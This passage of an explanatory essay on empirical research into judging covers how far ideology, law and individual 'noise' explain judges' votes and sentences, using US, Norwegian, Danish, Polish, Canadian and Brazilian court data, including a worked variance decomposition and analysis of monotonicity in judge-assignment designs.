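Supreme Court Report's data show how much less divided the Court can look when unanimous cases are counted. Clarence Thomas and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed less often than any other pair, but they still took the same side in 52% of the decisions in which both took part. Excluding unanimous cases, they agreed in only about five of the remaining 32. Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson took the same side in 94% of all decisions. In at least seven of the unanimous cases, the justices agreed on who should win but not fully on the reasons.

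The divided cases contain some better evidence for the legalists. When the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, Gorsuch joined the three liberals, and Brett Kavanaugh wrote the lead dissent. In three of the seven 5–4 decisions, Kavanaugh joined the liberals and Gorsuch dissented. If each justice had a fixed place on a line from liberal to conservative, one of the two men would always be closer to the liberals, so no ordering could produce both line-ups. Something else moved at least one of them, and a view about what the law requires is a natural candidate. An attitudinalist could reply that the two men have different preferences about presidential power, or that any model of voting has to allow for some randomness. City Journal counts 11 cases in the term in which three or four Republican appointees dissented, and concludes that the justices are looking at legal issues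 and that one can't view the Court through a political lens. That conclusion goes too far, since the same article reports a sharp rise in ideological splits.

All of these figures leave out most of what the Court does. Empirical SCOTUS (2025) warns that argued cases do not fully represent the Court's decision-making, most of which consists of refusing appeals. The Court also rules on emergency requests, such as whether a policy may take effect while a lawsuit continues, usually without full argument. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counts 133 such rulings by the full Court in the same term, more than twice the number of argued cases, and describes the divisions as "homogeneously ideological". Morales (2026), in *A Troubling Milestone*, points out that many of these orders are unsigned and come with little or no explanation. A legalist can hardly cite such orders as evidence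 of legal reasoning.

### Norway and Denmark

Foreign courts can be used to test whether the role of a top judge itself leads to left–right division. Norway's Supreme Court is a good comparison because it has had nearly complete control over which cases it hears since reforms in the mid-1990s. Such control is thought to be one of the conditions that free American justices to vote according to their politics.

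Skiple, Bentsen and Hanretty (2020), in *The Government Deference Dimension of Judicial Decision Making*, studied 3,458 votes by 47 judges in 644 non-unanimous Norwegian cases from 1996 onwards. They placed the judges on a line using a model much like Martin and Quinn's. The model doesn't determine what the line means, so they checked whether judges at one end tended to prevail when a public authority won. They did this separately for different areas of law, including economic disputes, human rights and criminal sentencing.

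The clearest pattern was in civil cases, where judges at one end of the scale were more willing to side with public authorities. Economic cases, where one would expect left and right to disagree, showed no clear association. The government that appointed a judge also made little difference. Appointees of Social Democratic governments averaged −0.12 and the others −0.17, on a scale where judges' positions typically differ from the average by about one unit. Judges' previous careers mattered more. Former academics were about one unit less deferential to the government than former private lawyers or career judges.

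Norwegian judges disagree in a consistent pattern, but not along party lines. Skiple and colleagues call the pattern partly political and partly legal, which seems right, because how far a court should trust the government is a question of constitutional law as well as politics. The model fits only modestly, though. It correctly classifies 74.7% of votes, while guessing that every judge always joins the majority would get 69.4% right. The lack of a link to the appointing government could also mean that governments did not choose judges for their politics, in which case it is weak evidence about whether the judges have political leanings.

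Denmark's Supreme Court divides far less. *Explaining Dissent Rates on a Consensual Danish Supreme Court* (Bentsen, McKenzie and Skiple) found that it was unanimous in more than 90% of its cases in 2014 and 2015. The court's procedures could explain much of this agreement, so it may not show that the law settled those cases. A separate board filters most appeals, and some cases arrive as of right, so the judges can't avoid easy ones. One judge drafts a judgment before the hearing. Afterwards the judges deliberate behind locked doors and write the decision together, dissenters included, usually within a couple of days. Candidates for the court must first sit on trial cases, and the existing judges grade them and decide whether to admit them.

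Custom also plays a part. Danish judges could not publicly dissent until 1936, or under their own names until 1958, and they have struck down only one act of parliament in about 150 years. Unanimity was lower in the 1990s, at around 78% on panels of five, and Danish law is unlikely to have become so much clearer since then. Bentsen and colleagues had no usable measure of the judges' ideology, so they can't tell whether the judges set their politics aside, share the same politics or keep quiet when they disagree.

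### Objections to the research on judges' politics

Brian Tamanaha doubts that lawyers around 1900 really believed in mechanical deduction, and he thinks the mistaken belief that they did has distorted political science. He argues that researchers started from a caricature in which law dictates everything, so any sign of politics seemed to disprove law's influence. He says this "distorting slant" leads them to exaggerate the role of politics. This is a fair criticism of how some scholars have framed their results. Moderate legalists never predicted that politics would have no effect, so finding an effect does little to refute them. But the criticism doesn't invalidate the correlations that researchers have found.

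In 2009, Edwards and Michael Livermore raised a more technical objection, that the studies leave out the most important parts of an appeal, including the case record, the governing precedents and the judges' deliberations, because these are hard to code. But when studies compare justices who hear the same case, the record and precedents are the same for all of them, so neither can explain why they vote differently.

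However, a comparison that holds the law constant cannot measure how much the law matters. If precedent determined the outcomes of 90 cases out of 100 and politics determined the other ten, conservative and liberal judges would agree in all 90, and ideology would explain every disagreement between them. A study of the disagreements alone would find that politics explains everything. Martin and Quinn fit their models to divided cases, as did Skiple and colleagues in Norway, so their studies have roughly this limitation. They had good statistical reasons for this choice, since unanimous votes contain almost no information about how judges differ. But their results describe only what divides judges when they disagree, and don't measure how often the law leads them to agree.

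Howard Gillman objects that justices may sincerely hold the legal views behind their votes. Law & Liberty's *How Much Judicial Politicization is There?* explains how honest judges could produce the correlations that Segal and Spaeth found. Nearly every mainstream political outlook has a coherent legal theory that tends to produce the results its supporters want. Presidents and senators, for political reasons, look for candidates who hold the convenient theory, and the judges then apply it sincerely. The same essay notes that even in search cases, ideology did not account for almost a third of the outcomes, though it acknowledges that some of this could be due to poor measurement of the justices' views.

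Fischman and Law accept part of the criticism, but doubt that legal and ideological motives can be separated as cleanly as either side assumes. Their example is Justice Antonin Scalia, who argued that judges should follow the original meaning of a legal text. He may have chosen this method partly because it tended to produce conservative results. Even if he didn't, his beliefs about the proper role of judges in a democracy were arguably political. The law also often gives judges discretion, and a judge who always uses it in a conservative direction is acting ideologically while doing what the law permits. If this is right, many decisions can't be attributed to law or politics alone, and a vote that is predictable from a judge's ideology may still be consistent with the law.

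Fischman and Law are more critical of how researchers measure ideology. Scholars use the word for a judge's wish to bring about some policy, for a tendency to favour certain kinds of parties, and for a philosophy of judging, often without saying which they mean. To measure it, they use a proxy such as the appointing president's party, infer it from the judge's own votes, or borrow scores calculated from other cases. When Fischman and Law compared these approaches on data from the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court, the estimated effect of ideology differed significantly depending on the measure. They favour measures based on judges' behaviour, which were more precise and performed better than the popular proxies. But these measures reintroduce the circularity that Segal and Cover's newspaper scores avoided.

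### Does a new precedent change how justices vote?

A more direct way to detect law's influence is to check whether justices vote differently after the law changes. In *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making* (2002), Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer proposed that certain landmark decisions establish a "regime", a framework for which facts matter in later cases. They do not expect precedent to dictate who wins. Their finding about probable cause in search cases came from a later application of the same idea.

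Richards and Kritzer first tested this idea on freedom of expression. In 1972 the Court drew a sharp line between laws that restrict speech because of its content and laws that regulate only when, where or how people speak. Richards and Kritzer fitted a statistical model that predicted the justices' votes from their ideology and the facts of each case, and tested whether the weights on the facts changed after 1972. They found that the weights did change, which suggests that a precedent had changed how the justices decided.

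Jeffrey Lax and Kelly Rader showed in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2010) that this kind of test finds regimes too easily. It treats each vote as an independent observation, but nine justices voting in the same case respond to the same facts and arguments. Suppose 100 cases produce 900 votes, and votes within a case have a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for the variables in the model. The usual correction divides the number of votes by 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.5 = 5, so the 900 votes hold about as much information as 180 independent ones. A test that treats all 900 as independent can therefore indicate a change in the law when there were only a few unusual cases.

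Lax and Rader used a stricter randomisation test instead. It repeatedly shuffles the data so that the supposed turning point has no real meaning, keeping votes that belong together in one block, and reruns the analysis each time. If the shuffled data often produce a change as large as the one in the real data, the real change is not evidence of a regime. With this test, they found little evidence that precedents affect votes.

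This removes much of the support for the regimes theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. The Court decides only a few cases a year in any one area, so a test that properly counts cases instead of votes can detect only large changes.

### An experiment with judges, lawyers and the public

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Dan Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether judges would decide the same legal question differently if it helped the other political side, which court records can't show. They recruited 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, measured their cultural values, and asked them to resolve two problems about the meaning of a statute.

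One problem was whether people who left reusable water containers on public land had broken a littering law. In one version they were helping migrants who had crossed the border illegally, and in the other they were construction workers. The second problem was about an official who disclosed confidential information, and the versions differed in which side of the abortion dispute was involved. Within each problem, the statute and the legally relevant facts were the same in both versions. If participants' answers depended on whether they sympathised with the group in their version, politics was affecting how they read the law.

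The public's answers followed their cultural values, and the students' answers did so only modestly less. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not. The judges were as divided as the public along cultural lines on questions such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, so their result can't be explained by their simply being moderates. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect people from this kind of bias, but only when they are reasoning about law.

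This experiment is some of the best evidence for legalism, because it used real judges and compared the same legal question with the politics reversed. But it included only two short problems, it was as artificial as a noise audit, and some judges may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Both problems concerned the wording of a statute, where lawyers share habits for deciding which facts count. Those habits may help much less in deciding whether the Constitution protects abortion or gun ownership.

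The design also tests for only one kind of ideological judging. Swapping the groups would expose a judge who bends a rule to help people they like, but not one who chooses a rule because it suits conservatives or liberals across cases overall and then applies it faithfully to everyone. The second judge could pass this test and still produce the voting record that the attitudinal model predicts.

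## The view that rulings depend on the individual judge

The attitudinal model and legalism both predict that two judges with the same politics, applying the same law, should usually reach the same result. A third view is that they often won't, because judges also differ in temperament, in their beliefs about punishment and in what they find important in a case file. Party politics is only one of these personal differences, and may be a minor one. If this view is right, a defendant's outcome depends partly on which judge the court happens to assign to the case.

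Marvin Frankel made this argument about sentencing in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), after seven years as a federal trial judge in New York. In a passage that Time quoted, he described judges' "almost wholly unchecked and sweeping powers" over sentences as "terrifying and intolerable". Frankel (1986) later recalled that he had to sentence someone within a week or two of joining the bench, and that law school had taught him nothing directly about how to do it. Few of his colleagues were better prepared. He complained that judges had firmer rules for setting the damages for a bent fender. The law allowed anything from no prison to 25 years for a bank robbery, and he came to believe that the sentence depended more on the judge than on the robber.

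In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) make the same complaint about professional judgment in general. They call sentencing "in part a lottery" because the sentence depends on which judge gets the case and on that judge's state of mind that day. They also studied 48 underwriters at an insurance company who set premiums for the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Underwriters have little scope for partisanship when pricing insurance, so people can evidently disagree this much without being partisan.

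### Fifty judges and twenty real files

Frankel's own evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he chaired the subcommittee that organised a proper test. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports how 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper. Over six weeks, each judge received about 30 presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants. Twenty of these were real reports, with identifying details changed, that the organisers chose to represent the courts' ordinary cases.

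| Offence in the file | Most severe sentence | Median | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years' prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years' prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years' prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years' prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years' prison | 5 years' prison |
| Possession of narcotics | 2 years' prison | 1 year's prison | 1 year's probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years' prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

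These ranges came mainly from disagreement among many judges, rather than from a few eccentric ones. At least six judges gave the bank robber 15 years or more, and at least six others gave him five years. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Without the five most severe and five least severe sentences in each case, the remaining judges still disagreed about this in 12 cases.

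The parole system would have narrowed some of the gaps. In the extortion case, the defendant could have applied for parole after one year under the most lenient sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest. But parole did not help a defendant who was sent to prison when another judge would have chosen probation.

Experience didn't seem to reduce disagreement, since judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed about as widely as the rest. Regular discussion didn't seem to reduce it either. Judges in the Eastern District of New York normally consulted two colleagues before imposing each sentence, and all of them had done so for at least two years, but they still differed greatly when they sentenced alone for the study.

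Partridge and Eldridge found that only two of the 50 judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient, so removing those three would have done little to reduce the disagreement. They took 13 of the cases and ranked the judges in each from 1, the most severe, to 50. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the midpoint, close to the roughly 27 expected if ranks had been assigned at random in each case. Of those 29, 26 were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten least severe in at least one other. Ranks exaggerate this movement somewhat, because a small difference can shift a judge by many places when many sentences are close together.

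### 208 judges and sixteen invented offenders

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, applied the method nationwide. In late 1979 interviewers visited 264 federal trial judges in their chambers, and the main sentencing results come from 208 of them. Each judge sentenced 16 invented offenders, each described by seven facts. One was a bank robber aged 18 to 24 who had no criminal record and pleaded guilty. He had followed the lead of others in the robbery, which brought in less than $1,000, and a weapon had seriously injured at least one victim.

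The average prison term across all the cases was seven years. Kahneman and colleagues say two randomly chosen judges would differ by more than 3.5 years on average when sentencing the same offender, while an article by the bank UBS gives Kahneman's figure as four years. The judges all favoured prison in only three of the 16 cases, according to a University of Chicago podcast with Sunstein.

Because every judge sentenced every offender, the data can also show how much of the noise is level noise, differences in average severity, and how much is pattern noise, differences in how judges respond to particular cases. The calculation treats each sentence as a sum of four parts:

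sentence = overall average + case effect + judge effect + remainder

The case effect is how far the average sentence for that offender lies above or below seven years. The judge effect is how far that judge's average over the 16 cases lies above or below seven years. The remainder is the part of the sentence's difference from seven years that these two effects don't account for. Suppose an offender gets nine years on average, and a judge is two years harsher than average overall. We would expect this judge to give the offender 11 years. If the judge gives eight, the remainder is −3, and something about this offender led a usually harsh judge to be lenient.

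For each part, Clancy and colleagues published the sum of its squares over all 3,328 sentences (208 × 16). Dividing that sum by 3,328 and taking the square root gives the part's typical size in years.

| Part | Sum of squares | Average square | Typical size | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 49,735 | 14.9 | 3.9 years | 45% |
| Judge (level noise) | 23,916 | 7.2 | 2.7 years | 21% |
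| Remainder (pattern noise) | 37,985 | 11.4 | 3.4 years | 34% |
| Total | 111,636 | 33.5 | 5.8 years | 100% |

The offender and the crime therefore account for 45% of the variation in prison terms, and the judges for the other 55%. Total squared noise is 18.6, of which 7.2 (about 39%) is level noise and 11.4 (about 61%) is pattern noise. This agrees with the claim by Kahneman and colleagues that differences in pattern are usually the largest source of noise. A typical sentence was √18.6 = 4.3 years away from the average for that offender. This is larger than the average gap of about 3.5 years between two judges, partly because squaring gives extra weight to a few very long sentences.

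Clancy and colleagues' published figures treat the 16 cases as 16 separate categories, so the case row already contains every difference between the cases' averages, including differences that come from combinations of facts, such as being an accomplice who pleads guilty. They nevertheless describe the 34% remainder as a mixture that includes the effects of such combinations, which would mean that some of it is not noise.

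The remainder includes occasion noise. Each judge sentenced each offender only once, so a single sentence can't show whether a judge was harsh because of a settled dislike of fraudsters or because of a bad afternoon. The researchers could partly separate the two by checking whether a judge's remainders varied with particular facts of the case. If judges had no settled reactions to these facts, each fact would still account for about a fifteenth of the 34% by chance, or 2.3% of the total variation. The type of offence accounted for 11.7% and the offender's record for 4.8%. Some judges were consistently tougher on robbers relative to fraudsters than their colleagues were, and others the reverse. The sum of money, the offender's age and role, and whether there was a trial each accounted for no more than would be expected by chance.

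### How much of the difference is political?

For 116 of the judges, Clancy and colleagues also tried to predict average severity from the judges' attitudes and backgrounds. Judges who called themselves liberal gave less prison time than conservatives, but ideology added only 3.5% to the variation explained. Region added 4.8%, with Southern judges harsher. Several beliefs about punishment added more than ideology, including how important the judge thought it was to keep criminals off the streets. All the factors together explained only about 40% of the variation in average severity.

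This is fairly good evidence that a judge's politics is a poor guide to how severely that judge sentences, but weaker evidence that politics hardly matters. Wanting to keep criminals locked up is itself part of many people's politics, and the 3.5% is only what the liberal or conservative label added to such beliefs. The analysis also used each judge's average over all 16 cases. A conservative who was hard on robbers and a liberal who was hard on fraudsters could have had the same average, so the analysis would have missed any political differences in the pattern noise.

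Judges also disagreed about what a sentence was for. A majority named the same main goal in only three of the 16 cases. In half the cases, judges who mainly wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave significantly longer prison terms than those with other goals. But the judges named their goal after choosing the sentence, so some may have named a goal to justify a sentence they had reached in another way.

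### Would judges agree more if it mattered?

The obvious objection to both studies is that the sentences were not real. Partridge and Eldridge conceded that the judges had probably taken less care than usual, since a few imposed unlawful sentences. A tough judge may also find it easier to be tough when the defendant's family is not in the courtroom. The researchers therefore looked separately at experienced judges sentencing for offences they saw regularly, who could rely on habit even if they read quickly. These judges' sentences varied about as much, and the researchers concluded that if the study exaggerated the differences between judges, it probably did so only slightly.

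They were less worried that the judges never met the defendants. A defendant who made a good impression in court might have received a shorter sentence from every judge, or from only some, but it would be odd if meeting the defendant had made only the harsh judges more lenient and only the lenient ones harsher. *The sound of uniqueness* (2021), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, points out that the experiments also left out the lawyers, whose arguments affect sentences. Kahneman and colleagues think the experiments understate how much judges disagree, because real cases are more complex and give judges more to disagree about. That is plausible, but a file with only seven facts might also increase disagreement, if each judge imagines the missing details differently.

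Uhl and Pickett (2025) avoided much of this problem in *Noise in judicial decision‐making*. They studied an exam in which aspiring judges in Poland must sentence a defendant from a court file of over 100 pages. Candidates have 390 minutes to read the file and write a full judgment with reasons, and the result affects their careers. All 232 candidates in the study worked from the same file, without knowing what the others had decided. Their judgments are hardly the "cheap talk" that Uhl considers answers to hypothetical cases to be.

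According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% of candidates chose a suspended prison sentence for the same offender, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At these rates, two randomly chosen candidates would choose different types of sentence about 60% of the time. Those who agreed on the type often disagreed on the amount. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years, and fines varied by orders of magnitude. For one theft, some candidates would have dropped the case or imposed a fine worth about six Big Macs, while others would have given the thief four months in prison or 300 hours of community service.

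The result counters the objection that judges disagree only because the file is thin or the task doesn't matter to them. But how much they disagree depends on the question. The candidates gave the same answer 91% of the time on whether to imprison this offender immediately, so two picked at random would differ only about 16% of the time.

The study also doesn't show how sitting judges would have decided. The candidates were at the start of their careers, and court practice might teach them the usual local sentence, although the American judges of 1974 showed no sign of converging with experience. The exam itself could have widened or narrowed the spread of sentences, since a candidate might choose an unusual sentence to show independence or a safe one to please the examiners. And because the candidates had only one file, the study can't separate those who are harsh in general from those who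 particularly disliked this defendant.

Courts where several judges vote on the same defendant show how sitting judges differ in real cases. Henrik Sigstad studied over 2,900 such cases, from courts including the US Supreme Court, the Norwegian Court of Appeals and an appeal court in São Paulo. He tested the assumption that a harsher judge is harsher towards everyone, which pattern noise violates. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes his results as a "green light" for leaders and decision-makers to keep using the random assignment of judges to evaluate legal and social policy. This suggests that pattern noise did not distort such evaluations much in those courts. It does not contradict the sentencing studies, because judges on a panel hear one another's views, and two judges who both vote to convict might still have chosen very different sentences.

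### The case for discretion

Many judges would object to having their work called "noise." According to *Sentencing Guidelines*, judges traditionally had wide discretion because offenders needed different treatment, and someone who knew the case could tailor the sentence to the person. In *Fear of Judging*, Stith and Cabranes defend exercising judgment as a judge's central task. Simple Justice warns that attempts to reduce noise bring consistency but reduce attention to differences between people and situations.

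This is a good argument for giving different sentences to different offenders, but it doesn't explain why the same offender, in the same case, should get probation from one judge and prison from another. If the details of a case justify leniency, they justify it whichever judge reads them. Frankel accepted that judges should consider an offender's personal circumstances, and he did not want every bank robber to get the same sentence. He objected to each judge deciding privately how much those circumstances should count, and proposed guidelines that would set approximate weights for all judges to use. Clancy and colleagues concluded that judges already followed guidelines of their own, which differed from one judge to the next.

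A defender of discretion can still reply that the law lets judges pursue several goals, such as rehabilitation and deterrence, and often does not rank them. That may mean no individual judge has made an error, but the complaint about unequal treatment remains. Dan Markel argued that punishment must be uniform across people to avoid being arbitrarily harsh or lenient, a view Hessick (2026) sets out and then criticises.

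The 1981 figures allow a rough test of how well judges used their discretion to fit sentences to offenders. If we treat the average sentence from all 208 judges as the best available estimate of what each offender deserved, the mean squared error of a randomly chosen judge is 18.6, the total squared noise. A rule imposing seven years on all 16 offenders would have no noise but would ignore every difference between the cases, and its mean squared error would be 14.9. On this measure, the rule would have come closer to the judges' average sentences than individual judges did.

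Nobody proposes such a rule, and it would be unjust too, because a first-time accomplice would serve as long as a career robber. The comparison also depends on these 16 cases and on a measure that penalises extreme sentences heavily. But it shows that careful attention to an individual offender can do that offender little good if each judge attends to different things. Courts can also reduce noise without giving each offender less attention. If three judges had sentenced each offender independently and the court had used their average, the mean squared error would have fallen from 18.6 to 6.2, and each judge could still have weighed the whole file as they saw fit.

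## What different grant rates say about disagreement

Outside noise audits, researchers can usually compare only judges' averages. If one judge grants 30% of claims and a colleague with a similar mix of cases grants 50%, they could disagree about anywhere from 20% to 80% of claims.

### From averages to individual cases

*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) sets out how much we can infer about two judges' disagreement from their average grant rates. Suppose two judges consider the same 100 claims, and Judge A grants 30 while Judge B grants 50. If both would grant x of the claims, A alone would grant 30 − x and B alone 50 − x, so they disagree about 80 − 2x claims. Since A grants only 30, x can be anywhere from zero to 30, which means the judges disagree about at least 20 claims and at most 80.

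For any two grant rates p and q, the limits are

|p − q| ≤ share of cases in dispute ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

The last term matters when judges grant most claims. For example, if one judge grants 70% of a set of claims and another grants 80% of the same set, they must agree on granting at least half of them, so they can disagree on at most the other half.

Two judges with the same grant rate can still disagree about many cases. If each would grant 40% of the same set of cases, they could disagree about anywhere from 0% to 80% of them. *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (2020) lists eight Philadelphia bail judges with detention rates between 39.5% and 43.2%. Two of them each detained 43.2% of defendants, but given the same defendants, they might have agreed about all of them or disagreed about as many as 86%.

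The top of the range looks far-fetched, because it requires the judges to have nearly opposite views of what makes a good claim. Two judges who each granted 40% of claims at random would disagree only 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). But Fischman warns against assuming that the true disagreement rate is near the bottom. Judges may agree about which claims are strong across all disputes, but if the clearest disputes settle, the ones left for a ruling may all look about equally strong.

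Supreme Court votes provide a check, because the justices decide the same cases. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted liberal 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those averages are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. The two justices actually disagreed in 41%.

The same reasoning extends to a whole court. Fischman imagines seven judges with grant rates of 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60%. The average gap between two of them is 21 percentage points, so a randomly chosen pair would disagree in at least 21% of cases. The rates total 230%, so the average case would get 2.3 of the seven votes. Disagreement is greatest if those votes are spread as evenly as possible, with two in most cases and three in the rest. A random pair would then disagree 50.5% of the time. For one group of New York asylum cases, the method gives a disagreement rate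 of between 29% and 52%.

If every case has one correct answer, these grant rates mean that at least 12.9% of the seven judges' decisions are wrong. The share is that low only if the correct grant rate is 30%, the middle judge's rate. If instead no judge makes mistakes, the law must allow either outcome in at least half the cases, because the judges who grant 10% and 60% would decide at least that many differently.

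Researchers can narrow the range of possible disagreement by splitting cases into types. Suppose two judges each grant 40% of claims overall, and half the claims come from one country and half from another. Judge A grants 70% of the first country's claims and 10% of the second's, and Judge B does the reverse. The judges must then disagree on between 60% and 80% of the claims from each country, so the range for all claims shrinks from 0–80% to 60–80%. Splitting helps only if the records contain the facts on which the judges differ, and those may include things nobody writes down, such as whether a witness seemed honest.

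### When a stricter judge is stricter in every case

Many studies avoid the problem by assuming that a judge who is stricter on average is at least as strict in every single case, which economists call monotonicity. The minimum disagreement then becomes the exact figure. With v as the share of cases in which the usually more lenient judge is the stricter one,

share of cases in dispute = |p − q| + 2v

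Monotonicity sets v, the share of cases in which two judges reverse their usual disagreement, to zero. Thomas voted liberal and Ginsburg conservative in 4% of cases. Their liberal voting rates differed by 33 percentage points, so they disagreed in 33 + 2 × 4 = 41% of cases. Each reversal counts twice because it cancels out an ordinary disagreement in the averages, so the 33-point difference leaves out both.

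Under monotonicity, judges with equal rates must decide every case identically. *Leniency Designs* (2025) points out a consequence that researchers can test without seeing two judges decide the same case. If two bail judges would detain exactly the same people, the average results for their defendants, such as the share eventually convicted, should also match. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2019) builds a broader test on this idea. If one judge detains one percentage point more defendants than a colleague does, then under monotonicity the extra detentions affect only 1% of defendants. They can't change the overall conviction rate by more than one point, so a three-point difference would need another explanation.

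Bail decisions in Miami failed the test that Frandsen and colleagues applied to them. The failure could mean that the judges disagreed about whom to detain, or that they influenced convictions in some way other than through detention. The reanalysis of the eight Philadelphia judges shows more directly that monotonicity fails, and gives the type of offence and the defendant's race as likely reasons.

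### A second judge's review in Canada

*Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) studies disagreement beyond these limits, using a court where two judges handle the same case in turn. Claimants rejected by Canada's refugee board can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. A screening judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, the case goes to a full hearing, usually before a different judge. Screening judges let 14% of claimants through, and 44% of those succeed at the hearing.

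The hearing offers a check on the screening. If two screening judges each let through 15% of claimants, one choosing at random and the other recognising strong cases, the second judge's claimants would win more often at the hearing. Among judges who let through about 15%, the share of their claimants who later won ranged from 38% to 48%, so some were better than others at choosing claimants whom a colleague would approve.

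To turn these differences into a rate of disagreement, Norris assumes that each case has a true strength, which judges perceive with some error. A judge approves the case if its perceived strength exceeds a personal threshold. Judges with lower thresholds approve more claimants, while smaller errors make a judge more reliable at picking the strong cases. He estimates that the median screening judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.08, compared with 1 for the strength of the cases.

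On these estimates, two screening judges with the same approval rate disagree about 13.2% of claimants, compared with 23.1% across all pairs of judges, including those with different approval rates. Because judges approve so few claimants, even the lower rate means that an equally strict colleague would have rejected 57.6% of the claimants a judge approved.

The 13.2% depends on the assumption that different judges' errors are unrelated. If every judge misread a badly drafted file in the same way, they would make the same error and agree. Without this assumption, the estimates show only that equally strict judges disagree about at least 3.6% of claimants. Norris defends the assumption by checking whether particular pairs of judges agreed unusually often, as they should if they shared a view of refugee law. He found no sign of this and concludes that judges disagree mostly because they misread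 cases, not because they hold different legal philosophies. However, when the same judge happened to handle both stages, that judge's errors at the two stages were clearly correlated. This could reflect a lasting preference for certain arguments, or the judge could have misread the same file twice.

Another version of *Judicial Errors*, which relies on weaker assumptions, also rejects monotonicity and finds disagreement in at least 17% of all appeals, two and a half times the minimum that existing methods give. The exact rate of disagreement in this court is therefore uncertain, but comparing judges' average grant rates clearly misses much of it.

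Norris also found that judges became more consistent with experience. He estimates that if every judge were in their first year, equally strict colleagues would reject 74% of the claimants a judge let through. If every judge had served more than ten years, they would reject 30%. The largest gain came after the first year, so Partridge and Eldridge could have missed much of it by comparing judges with more than five years on the bench to those with less.

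### How often the lenient judge is the stricter one

Panels show v more directly. Henrik Sigstad studied panel votes in five settings. According to his summary for BI Norwegian Business School, monotonicity failed in up to half of the cases in which judges disagreed. In a typical pair of São Paulo judges, for example, the usually stricter judge voted more harshly in 14% of the cases they heard together, and the usually more lenient judge did so in 3%.

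| Court | Divided cases that break monotonicity | Cases that break the weaker, average condition |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo Appeal Court | 35% | 11% |
| Brazilian Superior Court | 49% | 9% |
| US Supreme Court (criminal procedure) | 42% | 4% |

The table uses figures from the appendix to Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* (2026). A case counts in the middle column if even one pair of judges reverses its usual order. Nine justices form 36 pairs, and in the Supreme Court cases that break monotonicity, only about three pairs reverse on average. So in most of these cases, judges' usual severity is still a fair guide to how they vote.

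This helps explain why Sigstad finds little bias in studies that use judge assignment to measure the effects of rulings. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. Judge A would imprison 15 whom Judge B would release, and B would imprison 5 whom A would release, so A imprisons 10 more overall. If prison raises everyone's chance of reoffending by 30 percentage points, A's group has 15 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.3 = 3 more reoffenders than B's. Dividing by the 10 extra prisoners gives the correct answer, 30 points, even though monotonicity fails. But if prison raises the chance by 60 points for the five whom only B would imprison, and still by 30 for the others, A's group has only 15 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.6 = 1.5 more reoffenders, and the estimate falls to 15 points.

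Serious bias therefore requires many reversals and a very different effect on the people involved. Reversals also distort the estimate less when there are more judges. Suppose five judges imprison 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of defendants, and a particular defendant would go to prison under the second, fourth and fifth. This breaks monotonicity, because the 40% judge would imprison the defendant and the 50% judge would not. But the judges who would imprison this defendant have an average rate of 57%, and the other two average 40%. The case therefore satisfies average monotonicity, the weaker condition in the table's last column, and the defendant still gets a positive weight when researchers estimate the effect of prison.

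Sigstad's figures for São Paulo imply that if prison raised the chance of reoffending by 30 points for most defendants and by 60 points for those who break the weaker condition, a study would report an increase of about 27 points. At the US Supreme Court, the error would be less than half a point. Using a different method, Norris also found that the bias would be small, with even the high inconsistency he found in Canada shifting a standard estimate by only 5%.

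The reassurance doesn't extend to studies that try to measure the effect on everyone the court imprisons except those whom even the most lenient judge would imprison. Their method assumes that the most lenient judge is never harsher than any colleague, but this is false in 26% of the São Paulo cases. With the same effects of 30 and 60 points, the error there would be about six points.

Panels are also an imperfect guide to judges who sit alone, because judges on a panel are under pressure to agree. São Paulo judges' first votes, which their colleagues hardly influence, differ enough on average that two judges should disagree in at least 7% of cases, but pairs who sit together disagree in only 0.6%. Sigstad has to assume that this pressure suppresses reversals and ordinary disagreements in equal proportion. If judges give way more readily when they are on a side they don't usually take, panels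 understate how often monotonicity fails.

*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) shows theoretically that judges who weigh imperfect evidence rationally will violate even the weaker condition if the evidence is equally informative in both directions and they start without a strong presumption either way. The panel votes suggest that violations are uncommon in the courts Sigstad studied, but they can't rule out that violations are more common where judges decide alone. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs* (2026), a registered experiment that presents invented cases to Polish prosecutors, could provide a test.

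Passing the usual statistical tests is weak evidence that monotonicity holds. Sigstad ran these tests on panel votes, treating each vote as if it came from a separate case, as it would in ordinary court records. The tests did not detect that monotonicity failed in either São Paulo or the US Supreme Court, although he knew from the full data that it failed in both. For instance, judges who were strict on drug crimes also tended to be strict on other crimes, as they would if monotonicity held.

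### When assignment is not random

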